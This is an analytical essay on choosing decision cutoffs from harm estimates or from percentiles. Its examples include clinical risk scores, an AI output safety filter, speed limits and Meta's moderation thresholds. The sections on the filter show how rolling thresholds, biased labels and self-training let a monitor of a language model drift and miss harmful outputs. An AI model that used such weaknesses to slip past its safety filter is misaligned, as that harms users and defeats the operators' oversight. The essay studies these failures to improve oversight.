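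*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, when a model ranks cases correctly, a recalibrated version has the highest net benefit of all recalibrated versions if and only if it is calibrated at the cutoff. An operator unsure of the ratio between the harms of the two errors needs accurate scores across the whole range of possible cutoffs, which takes many labelled cases when the harm is rare.

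### Where harm figures come from, and whose harm they count

Some estimates of harm come from studies of health outcomes. The ADNEX estimates rest on published research, including two large screening trials. Vickers and colleagues give the simpler example of a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a stroke or serious bleeding in 1% of those who take it. If these side effects are as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the cutoff would fall to 5%.

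Djulbegovic and colleagues write this rule as the harm of treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk, multiplied by how much the patient minds the side effect compared with the disease. A patient who minds a stroke caused by treatment twice as much as the heart attack it prevents should wait for treatment until the risk of a heart attack is 20%. They also warn against counting the same event twice. If "disease" means having another blood clot, the doctor cannot estimate the probability of a clot and then count the clot again as a risk that follows from the disease. In such cases they treat the underlying condition as certain and set a cutoff on the risk of the event.

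Businesses can estimate the harm of each error from their own losses. When a bank approves a fraudulent card payment, it may lose the full amount, so the cutoff can vary with the size of the payment.

When records of outcomes can't settle how harmful each error is, researchers can ask people. Health economists run surveys in which people choose between states of health, and derive values from the choices. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried a quicker method on 95 postgraduate students, nearly all of them doctors. In groups, the students listed, rated and discussed the harms of acting on a false alarm and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among these harms. According to the formula, the cutoff is the share of points given to the harms of false alarms.

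All four groups settled on a cutoff between 50% and 53% for giving tuberculosis patients the longer and possibly more toxic treatment for drug-resistant disease, though one had started at 61% before a second round. When students from three of those groups instead decided whether to treat individual patients described to them, their decisions implied a cutoff of 36%. One group set the cutoff for switching HIV patients to second-line drugs in a poor country at 24%, and another set it at 42%, down from 46% before a second round. The 24% cutoff implies that a missed switch is three times as bad as a needless one, and the 42% cutoff implies that it is about 1.4 times as bad. The participants found the results acceptable, but cutoffs for the same decision can differ this much because they depend on who is on the panel as well as on the harm of each error.

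The figures also depend on whose losses are counted. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted that the best cutoff for a test depends on whether the doctor is concerned with harm to health or financial cost. Wynants and colleagues observe that doctors' values tend to differ from patients', and think the patients' matter more. For public policy, they would count losses to society, such as time off work, as well as the hospital's own spending. Similarly, a false block by the filter hurts its operator by annoying customers, while the victim of a poisoning may never have used the product. An operator that counted only its own losses could derive a high cutoff even if its arithmetic were correct.

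### The objection that nobody knows the harm

One objection to harm-based cutoffs is that the harms are hard to measure. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Wynants and colleagues concede that reliable estimates are rare and may not carry over to another place or time. Even in heart disease, one of the best-studied areas of medicine, American guidelines lowered the cutoff for preventive treatment in 2013, a later guideline raised it, and subsequent analyses of harms and benefits found that the new cutoff was still too low.

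Doctors have not widely adopted the formula either. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that its cutoffs have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors use. They attribute the gap partly to people misapplying the formula, including the double counting described above, and partly to ignoring what patients value.

The formula also adds up expected harms, so it treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to a larger chance of a proportionately smaller loss, which a risk-averse person might reject. Correcting for this is not simple, because *Cutoff Threshold Decisions for Classification Algorithms with Risk Aversion* finds that risk aversion can move the best cutoff in either direction, depending on the share of true cases and the cost ratio.

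Because nobody can measure how much worse a miss is than a false block, an operator can also easily choose a ratio that gives the result they want. In the example, an operator tired of complaints about blocked answers could argue that a miss is 8 times as bad as a false block, instead of 19. The cutoff would rise to 0.11, and the filter would block 3,000 outputs instead of 10,000. The traffic data could not prove the lower ratio wrong. An operator can choose a percentile just as conveniently, but nobody would mistake it for a finding about harm.

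### Working with a range

Researchers who use decision curves reply that they do not need one agreed number. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, count it as an advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences. Investigators instead ask for the largest and smallest number of false alarms a reasonable person would accept to find one true case. For surgery on ovarian tumours, Wynants and colleagues consider cutoffs from 1%, for someone very worried about cancer, up to 50%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixed its range in advance at 5% to 30% for sending a sample for expert review or further tissue tests, which corresponds to accepting from 19 down to 2.3 false alarms per true case. If a model has the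 highest net benefit throughout such a range, everyone whose preferred cutoff falls within it can agree to use that model.

A wrong ratio often does little harm, too. In the ADNEX table, lowering the ratio from 16 to nine moves the cutoff from 6% to 10% but barely changes the number of women who die or become severely ill. Cases between two nearby cutoffs are close calls, so misjudging them does little harm. In the filter, ratios as far apart as ten and 90 lead to the same cutoff.

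Agreeing on a model doesn't settle the cutoff when the range of reasonable cutoffs is wide. ADNEX detects 98% of cancers at a cutoff of 6% and 76% at 50%, and both cutoffs are within the range that Wynants and colleagues consider reasonable. Other methods keep a measured loss under a set limit. They don't need a ratio of harms, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### Minimax regret

Dominitz and Manski study how to act when no single estimate can be trusted. They measure a choice by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best choice for the true state of the world, and pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a doctor knows only that a patient's risk lies between a low and a high value, the doctor following this rule treats when the midpoint exceeds the cutoff.

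Suppose an output's chance of being harmful could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.12, and passing a harmful output is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If the filter passes the output, the worst case is a chance of 0.12, where the expected loss is 1.4 false blocks higher than if it had blocked. If the filter blocks the output, the worst case is a chance of 0.01, where the expected loss is 0.8 false blocks higher than if it had passed. The filter should therefore block it. The midpoint of the range, 0.065, gives the same result because it is above the cutoff of 0.05.

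The rule does not account for how likely the extremes are. If the operator knew nothing about an output's probability, the midpoint would be 0.5, and the filter would have to block the output. An operator with no model would therefore block everything, even though 99.56% of the traffic is harmless.

Much of the paper concerns prediction models whose form is wrong, so even unlimited data would not make them accurate. For these models, the cutoff calculated from the harm of each error may not be the safest. In one computed example with four groups of patients, a logit model, a standard type of regression, had a worst-case loss of 0.31 at the calculated cutoff of 0.5 and 0.26 at a cutoff of 0.6. Loss is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the gap between perfect health and an untreated illness.

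When people have different stakes, using a single cutoff with accurate predictions can be worse than choosing a treatment for each group with no data. In an artificial example where the harm of treatment varied widely among the four groups, perfectly accurate predictions with the best single cutoff gave a worst-case loss of 0.28. Choosing a treatment for each group with no data gave 0.20, and accurate predictions with a separate cutoff for each group gave zero. Real guidelines also apply one cutoff to large and varied populations. American guidance on breast cancer has recommended considering a preventive drug for women whose predicted five-year risk exceeds 1.66%. This cutoff implies that, for all of them, failing to treat a woman who would develop cancer is about 59 times as harmful as treating one who would not.

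In all these results, the harms are known and the probabilities are uncertain, but the objection to harm-based cutoffs is mostly about the harms. A 2026 revision of the paper extends the formula to cases where the decision-maker must also estimate the harms, but reports no results for those cases.

Suppose people agree only that, for the example filter, a miss is between five and 200 times as bad as a false block. If the filter blocks 10,000 outputs, its largest possible regret is equivalent to 90,900 false blocks, which occurs if the true ratio is 200. If it blocks 100,000, its largest regret is 87,400, which occurs if the ratio is five. Minimax regret therefore narrowly favours blocking 100,000. But if someone persuades the group to lower the top of the range to 190, the first figure falls to 81,900 and minimax regret favours blocking only 10,000. An operator who wanted fewer blocks would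 therefore argue over the top of the range, where evidence is thinnest.

The decision also depends on the unit used to measure regret. With the original range of five to 200, counting regret in missed harmful outputs instead of false blocks reverses the decision, because the largest regret is then 560 for blocking 10,000 outputs and 17,480 for blocking 100,000. Both units describe the same disagreement about harm, and the minimax rule gives no reason to prefer either.

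## Whether a cutoff taken from present outputs makes present behaviour the standard

An operator tired of arguing about cost ratios may prefer a top-1% rule, which doesn't need one. The charge against such rules is that they turn whatever the system does now into the measure of what it should do. Written out, the charge has three premises:

1. The operator places the cutoff at a fixed position among the system's own recent scores.
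2. When the system produces more harmful outputs, its scores rise.
3. The operator then recomputes the cutoff from the new scores.

The cutoff therefore rises as the system gets worse. Outputs that the filter would have blocked last month now pass, although they are just as harmful.

The first premise is true of any percentile rule, and the second is true if the scores track harm. Most of the argument's force depends on the third, which people who make the charge often leave out.

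### A model that gets worse

Suppose the language model in the filter example gets worse after an update. It still produces a million outputs a day, and the filter's scores are still accurate probabilities.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.01 | 170,000 | 1,700 | 168,300 |
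| 0.001 | 800,000 | 800 | 799,200 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,700 | 989,300 |

Harmful outputs have risen from 4,400 a day to 10,700. The top two rows now contain exactly 10,000 outputs, so a rolling top-1% threshold moves from 0.1 to 0.5. The harm-based threshold stays at 0.05. The table below compares the two thresholds, again counting each false block as one unit of harm and each miss as 19.

| | Blocked | Precision | Recall | Harmful outputs let through | Harmless outputs blocked | Total harm |
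|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day, either rule | 10,000 | 26% | 59% | 1,800 | 7,400 | 41,600 |
| Worse model, rolling top 1% | 10,000 | 62% | 58% | 4,500 | 3,800 | 89,300 |
| Worse model, cutoff of 0.05 | 30,000 | 27% | 77% | 2,500 | 21,800 | 69,300 |

Under the rolling rule, the number of harmful outputs reaching users has risen by a factor of two and a half, but most of what an operator is likely to monitor looks the same or better. The filter blocks as many outputs as before, more of the blocked outputs are harmful, and fewer users have a reason to complain. Recall has barely changed.

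The harm-based cutoff doesn't hold harm constant either. It lets through 700 more harmful outputs than on the first day, because a worse model does more damage at any cutoff that doesn't block everything. But the number of blocked outputs triples, and somebody would presumably ask why. The rolling rule removes that warning by design. An operator who uses it could still notice that the cutoff has jumped from 0.1 to 0.5, if someone records the cutoff and checks the record.

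No single view about harm justifies both of the rolling rule's cutoffs, 0.1 on the first day and 0.5 later, except a ratio of exactly nine, which makes an operator indifferent to outputs that score 0.1. Someone who cares more about false blocks might defend 0.5, but they should then have used it on the first day too.

### Freezing the cutoff

An operator could instead calculate the top-1% cutoff, 0.1, on the first day and keep it. When the model gets worse, this fixed cutoff blocks the same 30,000 outputs as the harm-based cutoff and lets through the same 2,500 harmful ones, because no output scores between 0.05 and 0.1. The first premise of the charge is still true, since the fixed cutoff also came from a position among the system's own scores. Only the third premise no longer holds, and without it the cutoff does not drift.

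So the problem is refitting the cutoff to the system's own outputs. Refitting it to a fixed archive of outputs from an earlier model would do no harm, because the cutoff would come out the same every time.

The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a frozen percentile cutoff depends on the day the operator chose to set it. If the operator had installed the filter after the update, the top 1% of scores would have put the cutoff at 0.5, and the filter would have kept that cutoff even if developers later repaired the model. The repaired model's traffic would be identical to the first day's, but the filter would let through 2,500 harmful outputs, compared with 1,800 under the harm-based cutoff. Freezing the cutoff stops the standard from slipping further but gives no reason to think the standard was right to begin with.

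### A model that gets better

Rolling thresholds make the opposite error when a model improves. Suppose developers reduce the number of outputs in each of the top four rows of the first day's table to a tenth. The model then produces 100 outputs at 0.9, 200 at 0.5, 700 at 0.1, 9,000 at 0.01 and the remaining 990,000 at 0.001. Harmful outputs fall from 4,400 to 1,340.

The rolling rule still blocks 10,000 outputs, so its cutoff drops to 0.01. It catches 350 harmful outputs and blocks 9,650 harmless ones. The 0.05 cutoff blocks only 1,000 outputs, of which 260 are harmful and 740 harmless. The rolling rule catches 90 more harmful outputs but blocks 8,910 more harmless ones, or 99 for each extra catch. Since missing a harmful output does only as much harm as blocking 19 harmless ones, the rolling rule results in more total harm, 28,460 compared with 21,260.

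Developers who make a model safer would then get no credit for it. Users would see as many refusals as before, and nearly all would be mistakes. A frozen top-1% cutoff would again match the harm-based one.

### When the scores change and the model does not

In these examples the filter's scores stayed accurate. If they don't, the rolling rule can be the best of the three.

Suppose the first day's traffic is scored by a new version of the filter that understates the odds of harm tenfold. Outputs with a true probability of 0.9 score 0.47, those at 0.5 score 0.09, and those at 0.1 score 0.011. The ranking is unchanged, so a rolling top-1% rule blocks the same outputs as before. The harm-based cutoff of 0.05 blocks only 3,000, as it did with overconfident scores, and total harm rises from 41,600 to 48,600. The frozen cutoff of 0.1 blocks only 1,000, for a total harm of 66,600. Freezing the cutoff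 therefore protects the operator against changes in the model being filtered but exposes it to changes in the filter.

A change in the model and a change in the filter can have similar effects on the scores. When the example model got worse, the share of outputs scoring 0.1 or more rose from 1% to 3%. A new version of the filter that overestimated the risk of unchanged outputs could produce a similar rise. The operator should leave the cutoff alone in the first case and either raise it or correct the scores in the second, but a rolling rule raises the cutoff in both.

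Labelling a small sample of outputs would usually show whether the filter's scores are accurate. Of every 200 outputs scored 0.1, about 20 are harmful if the scores are accurate, but only about two if the filter overstates the odds of harm tenfold. One reviewer could probably find out which is true in an afternoon, so it is hard to excuse an operator who recomputes a cutoff for years without checking.

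### Labels that come only from flagged cases

Operators who do collect labels often label only the cases the system has flagged, since someone has to review those anyway. On the first day, reviewers who read all 10,000 blocked outputs would find 2,600 harmful ones, a precision of 26%. They could not estimate recall, because the 1,800 harmful outputs the system missed are among the 990,000 that nobody has read, about one in every 550.

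When the model gets worse under a rolling rule, the same reviewers find 6,200 harmful outputs. That could be because the model has deteriorated or because someone has improved the filter's ranking, and the reviewers can't tell which from the reviewed cases alone. Complaints don't help, because a user whose harmless request is refused may write in, but a user who wanted instructions for a poison and got them has no reason to. Lenders have the opposite problem, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

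Tuning a cutoff on such labels can make it drift even when nothing else changes. Consider an operator who starts at 0.1, labels the blocked outputs each day, and moves to whichever cutoff maximises the Youden index on those labels. With labels for all the traffic, the index picks 0.01. With labels for flagged outputs only, the result is very different:

| Day | Cutoff in use | Outputs blocked and labelled | Harmful outputs let through | Best cutoff on those labels |
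|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 3,500 | no other score left |

At the current cutoff, every labelled output was flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 100%, specificity appears to be zero, and the index is zero. Any higher cutoff that separates harmful from harmless outputs at all looks better. The operator has no labels below the current cutoff, and so could never find a reason to lower it. Two increases, each supported by a statistic, nearly double the filter's misses on identical traffic.

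The gap in the labels also makes it hard to set a cutoff from estimates of harm. An operator who distrusts the scores can look for the point at which one output in twenty is harmful, as Elkan suggested. But reviewers have only seen outputs that score 0.1 or higher, and at 0.1 one in ten is harmful. The right cutoff must be lower, and the operator can't tell from the data how much lower. The remedy is below-threshold testing, in which staff review a sample of the cases just under the cutoff. U.S. Bank ran such tests on its money-laundering alerts and then abandoned them.

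### How harm estimates can absorb present practice

A cutoff derived from estimates of harm can still depend on the system's past behaviour, because past decisions can affect the probabilities or the harms used to calculate it.

The filter's old decisions affect the probabilities when developers retrain it on its own record. If the training data count every unreviewed output as harmless, the filter learns that anything like an output it once passed is safe. In the example, outputs that deserve a score of 0.01 or 0.001 would now get zero. An operator with a ratio of 19 would notice no difference at first. But suppose a serious incident persuades the company that a miss is 200 times as bad as a false block. The new cutoff is about 0.005, which would block 100,000 outputs on the original scores. On the retrained scores, it blocks the same 10,000 as before, so the company's new judgment about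 harm has no effect.

Records of harm can also be skewed. Suppose one in ten wrongly blocked users complains, but the company hears about only one in a hundred of its misses. An analyst who counted complaints and reports would understate the ratio by a factor of ten, estimating 1.9 when the true ratio was 19. With the resulting cutoff of 0.34, the filter would block 3,000 outputs on the first day's traffic instead of 10,000.

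The most direct way is to infer the ratio from the cutoff already in use. After the model got worse, the rolling rule's cutoff of 0.5 implied a ratio between one and nine. An analyst who took five as a fair summary of company practice would derive a cutoff of one in six, which would block exactly the outputs that the rolling rule already blocks. The analyst would then give management a report that describes the threshold as harm-based but contains no information about harm.

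Something similar could happen in medicine. Djulbegovic and colleagues noted that the formula's cutoffs have seemed far from the ones doctors use. Correcting mistakes in how people apply the formula is legitimate, but an analyst who adjusted the harm estimates until the formula agreed with the doctors would only be describing what doctors do.

Some dependence on present practice is appropriate, however, because a harm estimate has to describe the conditions in which a decision takes effect, including how well other people will deal with a mistake. The ADNEX estimate of the harm from a missed ovarian cancer is high partly because general surgeons often treat these women. If hospitals changed that, a miss would do less harm and the cutoff should rise. The reasoning is circular only when the evidence for the cutoff comes from decisions that the same cutoff produced.

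### Acceptable risk and the *Challenger*

This debate is much older than automated filters. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk the public would accept from a technology by comparing the risks and benefits of activities people already tolerated. He concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Using his method, a regulator could hold a new power station to the standard implied by existing hazards.

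Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues criticised this reasoning, which they called bootstrapping, in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). It assumes that society has already reached a sensible balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. But people may live with a hazard because they don't know about it, can't afford to avoid it, or lack the power to object. A standard based on such hazards preserves the effects of these conditions and favours the status quo.

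They also argued that people choose between options and accept a risk only as part of the option they choose. In the example, an operator with a ratio of 19 can defend letting through 1,800 harmful outputs a day because, with these scores, every other cutoff does more harm. If a filter that ranked outputs perfectly became available, letting through the same 1,800 would be indefensible because the operator would have a better option. A percentile of present scores contains no information about alternatives.

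Fischhoff and colleagues saw some value in bootstrapping, because long experience with a hazard can reflect considerations that a formal analysis leaves out. They also thought no single method was good enough to use alone. I think most operators would agree that this defence is weak for a filter when the experience consists of last week's traffic.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation's standards can gradually loosen. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and its contractor studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and kept flying. The damage recurred on later flights and was sometimes worse, and each safe return made that amount of damage look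 normal. In January 1986 *Challenger* launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, a joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed their rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. At each step they compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived, and the difference was small. A rolling threshold makes the same comparison automatically. If a model gets a little worse every day, each day's cutoff is close to the previous day's, and only someone who compares the current cutoff with the original will see how far it has moved.

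Her case is also a problem for harm-based rules. Besides past flights, the shuttle engineers relied on tests and calculations suggesting that the seals could survive more damage than any flight had yet caused. This estimate of consequences gave them a reason to continue, but it was wrong for the conditions of the last launch.

### Speed limits taken from traffic

Road engineers have used a percentile rule for decades, so there is evidence on whether such a standard drifts. To set a speed limit, they measure the speeds of vehicles with a clear road ahead and post a limit near the 85th percentile, the speed that 85% of those vehicles do not exceed. UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, traces the practice to the late 1930s and to the assumption that 85% of drivers are careful enough not to drive too fast for the conditions. Even then, engineers were supposed to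 adjust the figure to account for crashes.

Some evidence about harm once supported the rule. A 2017 study of speeding by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes research from the late 1950s on rural highways, in which drivers who went much slower or faster than most had a disproportionate number of crashes. Some studies placed the 85th percentile at the top of the safest range of speeds. But the NTSB found no strong evidence that this holds on all types of road, and UC ITS knows of no empirical study showing that the 85th percentile is the best speed for safety.

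The filter's cutoff follows the model's behaviour but normally has no effect on it, whereas drivers can see a speed limit and may respond to it. If a higher limit makes people drive faster, the 85th percentile will be higher in the next survey, which justifies another increase. The NTSB quotes a 2016 report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that calls the 85th percentile "a moving target that increases when speed limits are raised".

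The NTSB's best evidence for this is an outside study of rural interstate highways in Utah, where the state raised the limit from 75 to 80 mph on some segments. Average car speeds there rose by 3.1 mph, and the probability that a car exceeded 80 mph was 122% higher than the researchers would have expected without the change. At three nearby places where the limit stayed at 75, average speeds rose by 2.6 mph, and the probability of exceeding 80 was 89% higher. The NTSB interprets the increases at those three places as spillover, in which drivers who are used to a higher speed keep driving that fast on other roads.

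The NTSB's other evidence is weaker. After California raised the limit on some rural interstates in 1987, researchers found higher speeds than in 1985 on freeways two hours' drive from the nearest affected road. Spillover could explain this even at that distance, but so could a general rise in driving speeds. The NTSB also reports that Texas raised the limit on a 45-mile stretch of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 in 2012, and that the limit on a toll section later reached 85. These increases are consistent with a ratchet, but the NTSB gives no speed measurements from before and after each one.

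### A study that found little effect

The largest body of evidence on the other side comes from the Federal Highway Administration, which issues the national manual on road signs. For its *Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (1997), Martin Parker's consulting firm measured speeds at 98 sites in 22 states. Local agencies lowered the limit at 57 of them, by up to 20 mph, and raised it at 41, by up to 15 mph. The researchers recorded vehicles for 24 hours before and after each change, counting only those at least four seconds behind the vehicle in front, and took simultaneous measurements at comparison sites where the limit stayed the same.

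At individual sites, average and 85th percentile speeds generally changed by less than 2 mph in either direction, regardless of how much the limit changed. The most relevant sites are the 21 where agencies raised a limit from well below the 85th percentile to within 5 mph of it. If the ratchet worked on these roads, the 85th percentile should have risen, but it fell by 0.05 mph on average, with individual sites ranging from a fall of 3 mph to a rise of 2 mph.

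One group of sites, where agencies raised the limit by 10 or 15 mph, may show a small effect. The 85th percentile speed rose by 0.5 mph at these sites and fell by 0.7 mph at the comparison sites, a difference of 1.2 mph in the direction expected from the ratchet. However, FHWA warns that such comparisons may be biased because its researchers chose the comparison sites separately.

The choice of sites probably explains much of the result. Agencies wouldn't let the researchers assign limits at random, so the study used places where officials already planned a change. The average section was 1.7 miles long, and most were two-lane roads in rural areas and small communities. Limits were typically below the average speed of traffic, so most drivers were ignoring them. Raising a limit that few people obey should have little effect on how fast they drive. FHWA says the findings apply only to the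 sites studied and perhaps to similar ones.

The same publication also covers four rural interstate sections, more like Utah's roads, where states raised the limit from 55 to 65 mph in 1987 and 1988. The 85th percentile speed rose by 1 mph at two sites and by 2 mph at another, and did not change at the fourth. Four sites are too few to prove much, and FHWA warned against generalising from them. Still, the results suggest that the two bodies of evidence disagree partly because freeways differ from ordinary roads.

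### How far a ratchet would go

Even where drivers speed up in response to a higher limit, the limit need not rise for ever. Let r be the share of any increase in the limit that appears as an increase in the 85th percentile speed. Suppose the 85th percentile speed is 5 mph above the limit, and engineers raise the limit by 5 mph to match. Traffic speeds up by 5r, engineers raise the limit by 5r, traffic speeds up by 5r², and so on. If r is below one, the increases in the limit add up to 5/(1 − r) mph.

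In Utah, average speed rose 3.1 mph after the limit rose 5 mph. If average speed is a fair stand-in for the 85th percentile, r is about 0.62, and the limit would eventually rise by about 13 mph in total. At the four interstate sites, raising the limit by 10 mph raised the 85th percentile by an average of 1 mph, so r is 0.1 and a first increase of 5 mph would lead to a total of 5.6 mph. At the 21 ordinary sites, r was about zero, so the limit would rise by only the original 5 mph. The calculation assumes that r stays the same at every speed, which nobody has shown, but it suggests that drift could more than double the first increase on some roads and may not occur on others.

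Even if raising limits had no effect on speeds, the percentile rule would still have a problem. If drivers sped up for some other reason, such as quieter cars or less policing, the next survey would find a higher 85th percentile, and engineers who follow the rule would raise the limit. The example model likewise got worse for reasons unconnected with the filter's cutoff. FHWA's study tested whether limits raise speeds, so it leaves open whether faster driving leads to higher limits.

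The study also describes earlier research in St. Paul, Minnesota, where compliance improved because the standard moved. Officials raised the limit on seven sections of road from 30 to 35 mph, and the share of drivers obeying it rose from 36% to 80%. The 85th percentile speed barely changed, going from 35.5 to 35.8 mph. FHWA says that such gains at its own sites reflect a change in how compliance is measured, not in how people drive. The rolling filter's precision rose from 26% to 62% as the model got worse, and that gain may also reflect a change in the standard.

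### The alternative and the present US rule

A harm-based speed limit depends on how badly a crash would injure people. The NTSB cites an estimate that a pedestrian hit at 20 mph has a 5% chance of dying, compared with 45% at 30 mph and 85% at 40 mph. Under the safe system approach, a street where cars and pedestrians mix gets a limit low enough for people to survive the likely crashes, however fast drivers now go. Sweden and the Netherlands have used versions of this approach for years.

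In the United States, city officials told the NTSB that they wanted lower speed limits but often couldn't get them, because state policies emphasised the 85th percentile speed. The NTSB estimated that 49% of speeding-related fatal crashes inside cities in 2015 happened on state-run roads. It recommended that FHWA delete its guidance that limits should be within 5 mph of the 85th percentile speed and require engineers to consider previously optional factors such as crash records. It also recommended that FHWA bring the safe system approach into the rules for urban roads.

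FHWA has followed part of this advice. The 11th edition of its manual took effect on 18 January 2024, and FHWA gave states two years to adopt it. FHWA (2026) adopted a revision on 5 March 2026, but it made only minor technical and editorial corrections, according to a notice from the standards agency NIST. *Setting Speed Limits*, a guide from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), explains the current rule. Engineers must study the road and its surroundings, and they should not set the limit from the 85th percentile alone. The 5-mph guidance now applies only to freeways, expressways and rural highways outside built-up areas, and only after engineers have considered the other factors, found no reason in them to choose a different speed, and looked at practical ways of slowing traffic.

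Freeways are also where the evidence of drift is strongest, so the rule keeps the percentile where it may be least stable. This is reasonable in that freeways have no pedestrians and are designed for high speeds, although Utah's results came from the same kind of road.

The rule does contain a partial safeguard. *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), FHWA's guide for engineers, includes trends in speed among its six factors for a study, which requires engineers to compare a new survey with earlier ones. An engineer who sees that the 85th percentile has risen since the limit was last increased can ask whether that increase caused the rise. The operator of a rolling filter could make a similar check by comparing each day's cutoff with the first.

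## Content moderation

A social media company can change a cutoff overnight. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered some of its cutoffs in October 2023 and announced in January 2025 that it would raise many of them. Both times, it justified the change by citing the harm that one kind of error was causing.

### Several cutoffs on one score

A large platform runs new posts through classifiers, models that score how likely a post is to break a particular rule. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a high cutoff. It may send posts with lower scores to a human reviewer, or leave them up but show them to fewer people, which platforms call demotion or reduced distribution.

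The cost formula produces these extra cutoffs once it includes review. Suppose the million outputs in the example are posts, reviewers are always right, and a wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm, a miss as 19, and a review as 0.2. For a post with probability p of being harmful, the expected harm is 1 − p from automatic removal, 0.2 from review, and 19p from leaving the post up. Automatic removal does the least harm when p is above 0.8, leaving the post up does the least when p is below about 0.0105, and review does the least in between. The platform would automatically remove the 1,000 posts at 0.9 and send 9,000 to reviewers. Total harm, including review, would be 36,100, compared with 41,600 for a single cutoff at 0.05.

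Without reviewers, the cutoff for automatic removal falls from 0.8 back to 0.05. So a shortage of staff can justify a much lower cutoff even when estimates of harm stay the same.

When staff can review only some of the 9,000 posts, they should start with those at 0.1. Automatically removing one of these causes 0.9 units of harm on average, compared with 0.5 for a post at 0.5, so reviewing it prevents more harm. A queue that puts the highest scores first reverses this order. Since 2020, Meta has also ranked its queue by how severe a post is and how fast it is spreading.

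Demotion gets a lower cutoff than removal because it does less damage when the classifier is wrong. If demotion prevented half the harm of a harmful post and did a tenth of the damage that removal does to a harmless one, a platform without reviewers should demote posts that score above about 0.01 and remove those that score above about 0.09.

### Probability and severity

Smaller platforms often buy their classifiers. Some, like OpenAI's, score probability, while Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates severity from 0 to 7. Three invented posts show how much the two approaches can differ. The third column gives the number of wrongful removals that would do as much harm as one miss, and the last column applies the cutoff based on that number.

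| Post | Chance that it is harmful | Harm if missed | Remove at a probability of 0.5 | Remove if severe | Remove by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insult | 0.6 | 0.5 | Removed | Kept | Kept (cutoff 0.67) |
| Possible threat against a school | 0.05 | 200 | Kept | Removed | Removed (cutoff 0.005) |
| History of a bombing | 0.001 | 200 | Kept | Removed | Kept (cutoff 0.005) |

The probability rule removes the insult and keeps the threat. The severity rule correctly keeps the insult and removes the threat, but it also removes the history post because it does not account for how unlikely that post is to be harmful.

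In the table, all wrongful removals count as equally bad, which is a convenient assumption when the removed posts are insults but a poor one when they are war footage.

### Meta's lower cutoffs after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on Israel from Gaza that killed an estimated 1,200 people, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. Violent and graphic posts surged. Meta responded by lowering the confidence level at which its classifiers removed a post. According to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, the change covered four policies: Violent and Graphic Content, Hate Speech, Violence and Incitement, and Bullying and Harassment. It applied to content from Israel and Gaza in every language.

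Meta told the Board that it lowered the cutoff to put safety first. It expected to miss fewer posts that broke its rules, including where it had too few reviewers, but to remove more posts that did not. This is close to a textbook harm-based change, although the shortage of reviewers alone could have justified a lower cutoff.

The Board did not publish the old and new cutoffs. That October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported the cutoffs for a related measure, which hid hostile comments. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was 80% certain that it broke the rules. After the attack, Meta lowered the cutoff from 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East, and later to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were calibrated, a cutoff of 80% implies that missing a comment that breaks the rules is a quarter as bad as wrongly hiding one that doesn't, while a cutoff of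 25% implies that it is three times as bad. The extra comments hidden under the 25% cutoff would have scored between 25% and 80%, and the harmless share would have ranged from 75% at the lowest scores to 20% at the highest.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision concerns an Instagram video from the second week of November. It showed dead or injured people, including children, on the ground after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. A caption blamed the Israeli army. Meta's systems removed the video under the Violent and Graphic Content policy and rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the policy prohibited, but said the post should have stayed up with a warning even if it did, because the user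 was raising awareness.

The Board overturned the removal and wrote that the lower cutoff "may have" made the problem worse, but the evidence for that is thin. Meta rejected the appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules, so the old cutoff might have removed it too. The written rule also banned visible organs outright, although the policy's stated purpose allowed graphic images that condemn violence or draw attention to it. Even a perfectly calibrated probability that a post breaks that rule would therefore be a bad estimate of harm.

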